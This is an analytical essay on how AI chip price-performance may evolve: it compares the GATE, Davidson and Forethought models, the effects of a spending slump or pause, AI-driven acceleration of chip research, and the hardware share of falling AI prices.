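H is the number of operations a year that a dollar of hardware can perform, H0 is its value in 2025, and Hmax is its ceiling. R is yearly research spending, which starts at $100 billion. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when spending rises, and φ measures how much harder progress becomes as chips improve. The constant θ is set so that H initially grows at the 27.5% a year that Epoch AI assumes. The fraction at the end starts at one and shrinks to zero as H approaches the ceiling.

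With *GATE*'s default values (λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.0769) and no ceiling, performance per dollar would in the long run grow λ ÷ φ = 1.8 times as fast as research spending. That is much less than Davidson's factor of 5, although *GATE* takes its returns to research from Davidson's work. Its documentation gives Davidson's estimate as 5.2 (range 4.3 to 7.1), based on GPUs from 2006 to 2022. Epoch AI treats this estimate as the return to researchers' labor, then assumes that labor grows less than proportionally with spending. But Davidson's figure already described the return to spending, so *GATE* may discount it twice.

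The ceiling is 100,000 times the starting value. Epoch AI calculated it by multiplying the most operations per joule that current chip technology could ever perform by the number of joules a dollar would buy if electricity cost a tenth of today's price, then spreading the result over ten years of use. The limit is generous because it leaves out the cost of making the chip. It also uses the energy limit for 4-bit numbers, while the starting value uses the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. By Epoch AI's figures, using 16 bits for both would lower the ceiling more than tenfold. The documentation gives a range of 1,000 to 10 million times the starting value, which is wide enough to allow for errors of this size.

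The ceiling slows progress long before stopping it. After a 100-fold improvement, two of the five factors of ten have been used up, and growth is 40% lower than it would be without the ceiling.

The equation has no delay between research and better chips, but *GATE* makes it expensive to add computing capacity quickly. Epoch AI cites a study of 635 chip factories in which the average time from the start of construction to production was 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. With the default settings, the cost per chip rises steeply as buyers try to expand faster. This reflects how a surge in demand raises prices, but the settings look too severe. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that AI compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Allowing for GATE's assumption that 30% of capacity wears out each year, the default settings imply that expanding at that pace would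 cost about 15 times the ordinary price per chip, far more than buyers actually paid.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, uses Davidson's returns but gives separate estimates for chip design and for the number of chips factories can make. It estimates that better chip technology could improve computing about 100-fold within the current approach to making chips, and about a million-fold in total if engineers could approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physics requires to erase one bit of information.

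| Model | Long-run growth of performance per dollar for each 1% growth in research | Room for improvement | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | about 5% | Limited by a ceiling | Past spending dominates the total, and new chips may need new or upgraded factories |
| GATE | 1.8% before the ceiling takes effect | 100,000-fold | Fast expansion is expensive, and better chips don't improve those already installed |
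| Forethought | about 5%, based on past data | 100-fold with current technology, a million-fold in total | Many months for new chips, years for new factories |

These ceilings are too far away to affect the next few years much. At 49% a year, a 100-fold improvement would take between 11 and 12 years, and a 100,000-fold improvement about 29.

### An illustration: four years of slower sales

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose that a slump halves the growth rate of experience (cumulative production) for four years. Suppose also that without the slump, performance per dollar would keep growing at 49% a year, the rate since 2023 that Epoch AI (2026) still gave in November.

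If progress follows a time trend, the slump has no effect and performance per dollar rises by a factor of 1.49⁴ = 4.9. If progress comes entirely from learning, as in Wright's law, the continuous growth rate of performance per dollar halves along with that of experience, and the factor is 1.49² = 2.2. If time and learning each account for half the original rate, the factor is 1.49³ = 3.3. Lafond and colleagues found a roughly equal mix for wartime production, though that is only a loose guide to chips.

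Computing that requires $1 million of chips today would require about $203,000 of chips in four years under the time trend, $302,000 under the mix and $450,000 under pure learning.

The slump in this example need not be a collapse. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If we measure experience in computing power, its growth rate would halve if sales stayed roughly flat for one year and then grew by 58% a year. A worse slump, in which sales stayed flat for all four years, would widen the gap:

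| Sales over the next four years | Time trend | Equal mix | Pure learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5-fold a year, as before | 4.9× | 4.9× | 4.9× |
| Grow slowly enough to halve the growth of experience | 4.9× | 3.3× | 2.2× |
| Stay flat | 4.9× | 2.9× | 1.7× |

A trend driven by research would respond later. For the first year or two, chipmakers would still be launching products designed before the slump, so performance per dollar would rise almost as quickly as before. Growth would slow once the generation that had lost its funding reached buyers, and stay slow for a while after sales had recovered. If growth continued at 49% a year for two years and then halved, performance per dollar would rise 3.3-fold over four years, the same as for the equal mix. After two years, however, it would have risen 2.2-fold on the research path and 1.8-fold under the mix. Someone who looked only at the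 end of the slump could not tell a delayed effect of research from a partial effect of learning.

Uncertainty about the trend matters almost as much as the choice of explanation. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the trend is 36% to 66% a year. Across this range, if experience growth halved, price-performance would increase 3.4- to 7.6-fold under the time trend, 2.5- to 4.6-fold under the mix and 1.8- to 2.8-fold under pure learning.

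### Would a pause in AI spending slow hardware progress?

Governments or companies might pause the training of more powerful AI models because they consider it dangerous, or investors might cut spending because they expect poor returns. If chips keep improving in the meantime, a developer who resumes training after four years can buy 4.9 times as much computing with the same budget, so a pause meant to prevent rapid change could end with a large jump. If chip progress depends on sales, the lost sales would slow it and the jump would be smaller.

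The best argument that hardware would keep improving is that research budgets are small compared with chip revenue. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia could have covered its operating expenses even with 80% less revenue and a gross margin of 50% instead of 75%. Makers of phones and other computers also help pay for new process nodes, and governments fund chip research for security reasons. A pause in training might not reduce chip sales much, because people would still need chips to run existing models.

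*GATE*'s default values support this view. If research spending halved, progress would initially slow by only 9%, because 0.5^0.14 = 0.91. If spending instead stayed at its current level for ten years, annual growth would fall gradually from 27.5% to about 19%, partly because of the ceiling.

The same cut has a much larger effect in Davidson's simple formula. Halving yearly research spending halves the growth of cumulative spending, so performance per dollar would grow by 12.5% a year instead of 25%. Davidson's full model predicts a smaller effect because it assumes that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Even steady spending might not keep growth from slowing, since each doubling of chip density has taken more research than the last.

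AI chips may be more exposed to a slump in demand than other chips. Much of their improvement came from circuits and number formats that companies designed for AI customers, and the companies could reassign their engineers if they lost those customers. Nvidia's high margins don't protect its suppliers. Memory makers could delay new production lines if they expected lower sales, just as Intel gave up on memory chips in the 1980s.

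The difference between a 9% and a 50% slowdown comes largely from one parameter, λ, and the evidence for its value is weak. *GATE*'s value starts from a study of Stockfish, a chess program, which Epoch AI chose because the data were much better than for other technologies. The study found that progress rose with researchers' labor to the power of 0.4. Epoch AI multiplied this exponent by 0.35 to convert labor into money. There is no obvious reason to expect funding to affect chip factories as it affects a chess program.

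A pause of a year or two would probably have little effect on the chips available when it ended. A pause of five years or more would be more likely to slow chip progress, especially if companies expected it to last. Chipmakers choose what to develop based on expected sales, so they might cut research on AI chips as soon as governments announced a long pause, but continue it through an equally deep slump they thought was temporary.

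### Would AI systems speed up chip research?

If AI systems could do the work of chip researchers, research input could grow much faster than the human workforce. Better chips would then run more AI researchers for the same money, and those researchers would design even better chips. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how many times performance per dollar doubles each time cumulative research doubles, a number that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call r.

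Suppose the amount of AI research a company can afford rises in proportion to performance per dollar. Doubling the research total a second time takes twice as much work as the first doubling, but the company now has 2^r times as many AI researchers. The second doubling therefore takes 2 ÷ 2^r times as long as the first, so progress accelerates whenever r is above one. With r = 4, the second doubling takes an eighth of the time, and with r = 0.5 it takes 1.4 times as long.

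In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated r for chips by starting with 5, the historical figure for all research inputs, and adjusting it. AI would replace the thinking but not the laboratories, so they counted only thinking, which they assumed makes up 60% of the input. This lowered r to 3. They then doubled it to 6 because developers can use better chips to train more capable models as well as to run more copies. Finally, they lowered it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made, and allowed for a further reduction because some experts think chips are approaching fundamental limits. They gave the loop a roughly 65% chance of accelerating without help from better software, if regulation or other human decisions didn't hold it back.

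The starting figure of 5 is also the weakest part of the estimate. If some past progress would have happened without the research, the true return is lower, but it would have to be less than about a quarter of 5 for the same adjustments to bring r below one.

Davidson's 2023 report estimated that if AI did half of the tasks in chip research, progress would be two to eight times as fast, because human workers could concentrate on the other half. With unlimited AI workers for every cognitive task but no additional equipment, progress would be about 100 times as fast, though Davidson called that number a "wild guess". Five years before AI can do all cognitive work, the median doubling time of performance per dollar in the report's simulations is 2.7 years, and it falls to 0.3 years in the final year.

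The best argument against such a rapid speedup is that hardware research requires physical experiments. Forethought points out that this makes it harder to give an AI system automatic feedback on its work. Individual specialists at chip companies also hold much of the necessary knowledge and pass it on to their apprentices, so AI developers can't easily collect it as training data. For these reasons, Forethought expects AI to automate software research first.

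Manufacturing time also limits the loop, because AI can't use new chips to design the next ones until a factory has made them. Developing several generations at once lets a company launch chips often, but it doesn't remove this wait. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time needed to go around such a loop its generation time, and shows that many economic models of AI progress predict infinite growth by a certain date only because they allow this time to shrink toward zero. Suppose each trip around the chip loop takes at least a year, and chips improve 2-fold in the first year, 4-fold in the second and 8-fold in the third. The total gain is 64-fold in three years, which is faster than exponential growth but still finite. Ord's argument rules out the most extreme forecasts for chips but still allows a very large acceleration.

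High returns to research would also bring chip technology to its physical limits sooner. If r is about 4 and current technology has room for a 100-fold improvement, researchers would reach the limit once their cumulative effort had roughly tripled. Returns would fall well before then, and further progress would require a new kind of chip, which factories might need new equipment to make. The estimates of r and of the physical limits therefore support a burst of progress more than a long period of acceleration.

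More recent models do little to settle how chip research would respond. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which automation in one research field raises productivity in the others, and economic growth provides more money for research. In its simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. That result depends on much more than hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves modeling software, hardware and data as separate research sectors to future work.

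Chipmakers already design chips with software, so AI can improve their work before it automates whole jobs. The gains should come soonest in tasks such as circuit design, where a company may be able to produce a better layout in an existing factory. New lithography machines take longer because suppliers have to build them and chipmakers have to install them. Forecasts for the next few years should therefore allow for more progress in chip design than in manufacturing.

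### How much of the falling price of AI comes from hardware

The price of using AI falls much faster than the price of computing. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how quickly the cost of running language models on standard tests fell for a given score, using the prices that providers charged between April 2024 and November 2025. For the models that offered the best value at the time, this cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

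Gundlach and colleagues separated this fall into shrinking profit margins, better hardware and better algorithms. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. They therefore treated the price trend for open models as technical progress, and attributed the faster trend for other models partly to shrinking profit margins. They then divided the trend for open models by an estimate of hardware progress and attributed the rest to better algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data. The figures below are for a test of difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and a set of competition mathematics problems (AIME), with shares calculated from logarithms.

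| Source of the yearly price fall | Science questions | Share | Mathematics problems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 70% | 3.3× | 48% |
| Hardware | 1.4× | 21% | 1.4× | 15% |
| Competition | 1.2× | 9% | 2.5× | 37% |
| Total | 5.3× | | 11.7× | |

Gundlach and colleagues assumed the figure in the hardware row rather than measuring it. They took it from a 2024 Epoch AI analysis whose title gives a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.30, but mistakenly treated it as a 30% fall in cost, a factor of 1.43. The error makes little difference to the algorithm factor for the science questions, which would be 3.5 with 1.30 and 3.1 with Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49.

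The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model instead of only those that offered the best value, the estimated yearly price decline for the science questions shrank from a factor of 4.6 to 1.2, less than hardware alone was assumed to contribute. The 4.6 estimate is more relevant to buyers looking for the best value, but its 90% confidence interval is wide, from 2.2 to 9.6.

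Hardware gains are also hard to separate from software gains. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute capacity, counted in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much useful work. Faster memory and better software could both produce such a gain, but measuring hardware progress only by peak performance per dollar would attribute all of it to algorithms.

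If algorithms kept making a given ability three times cheaper every year, they would reduce its price 81-fold in four years. In the illustration above, hardware progress during a slump would reduce the price by a further factor of 2.2 if it came entirely from learning, or 4.9 if it followed a time trend. The total reduction would be about 180-fold in the first case and 400-fold in the second. For someone who wants to do the same task more cheaply, the cause of hardware progress therefore matters less than the pace of software progress.

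It matters more to frontier developers, whose costs have been rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned at greater length. Slower hardware progress would make each increase in scale more expensive. It could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limited compute as a possible constraint on software progress. If chips improved only 2.2-fold, the gain from algorithms might therefore be less than 81-fold.
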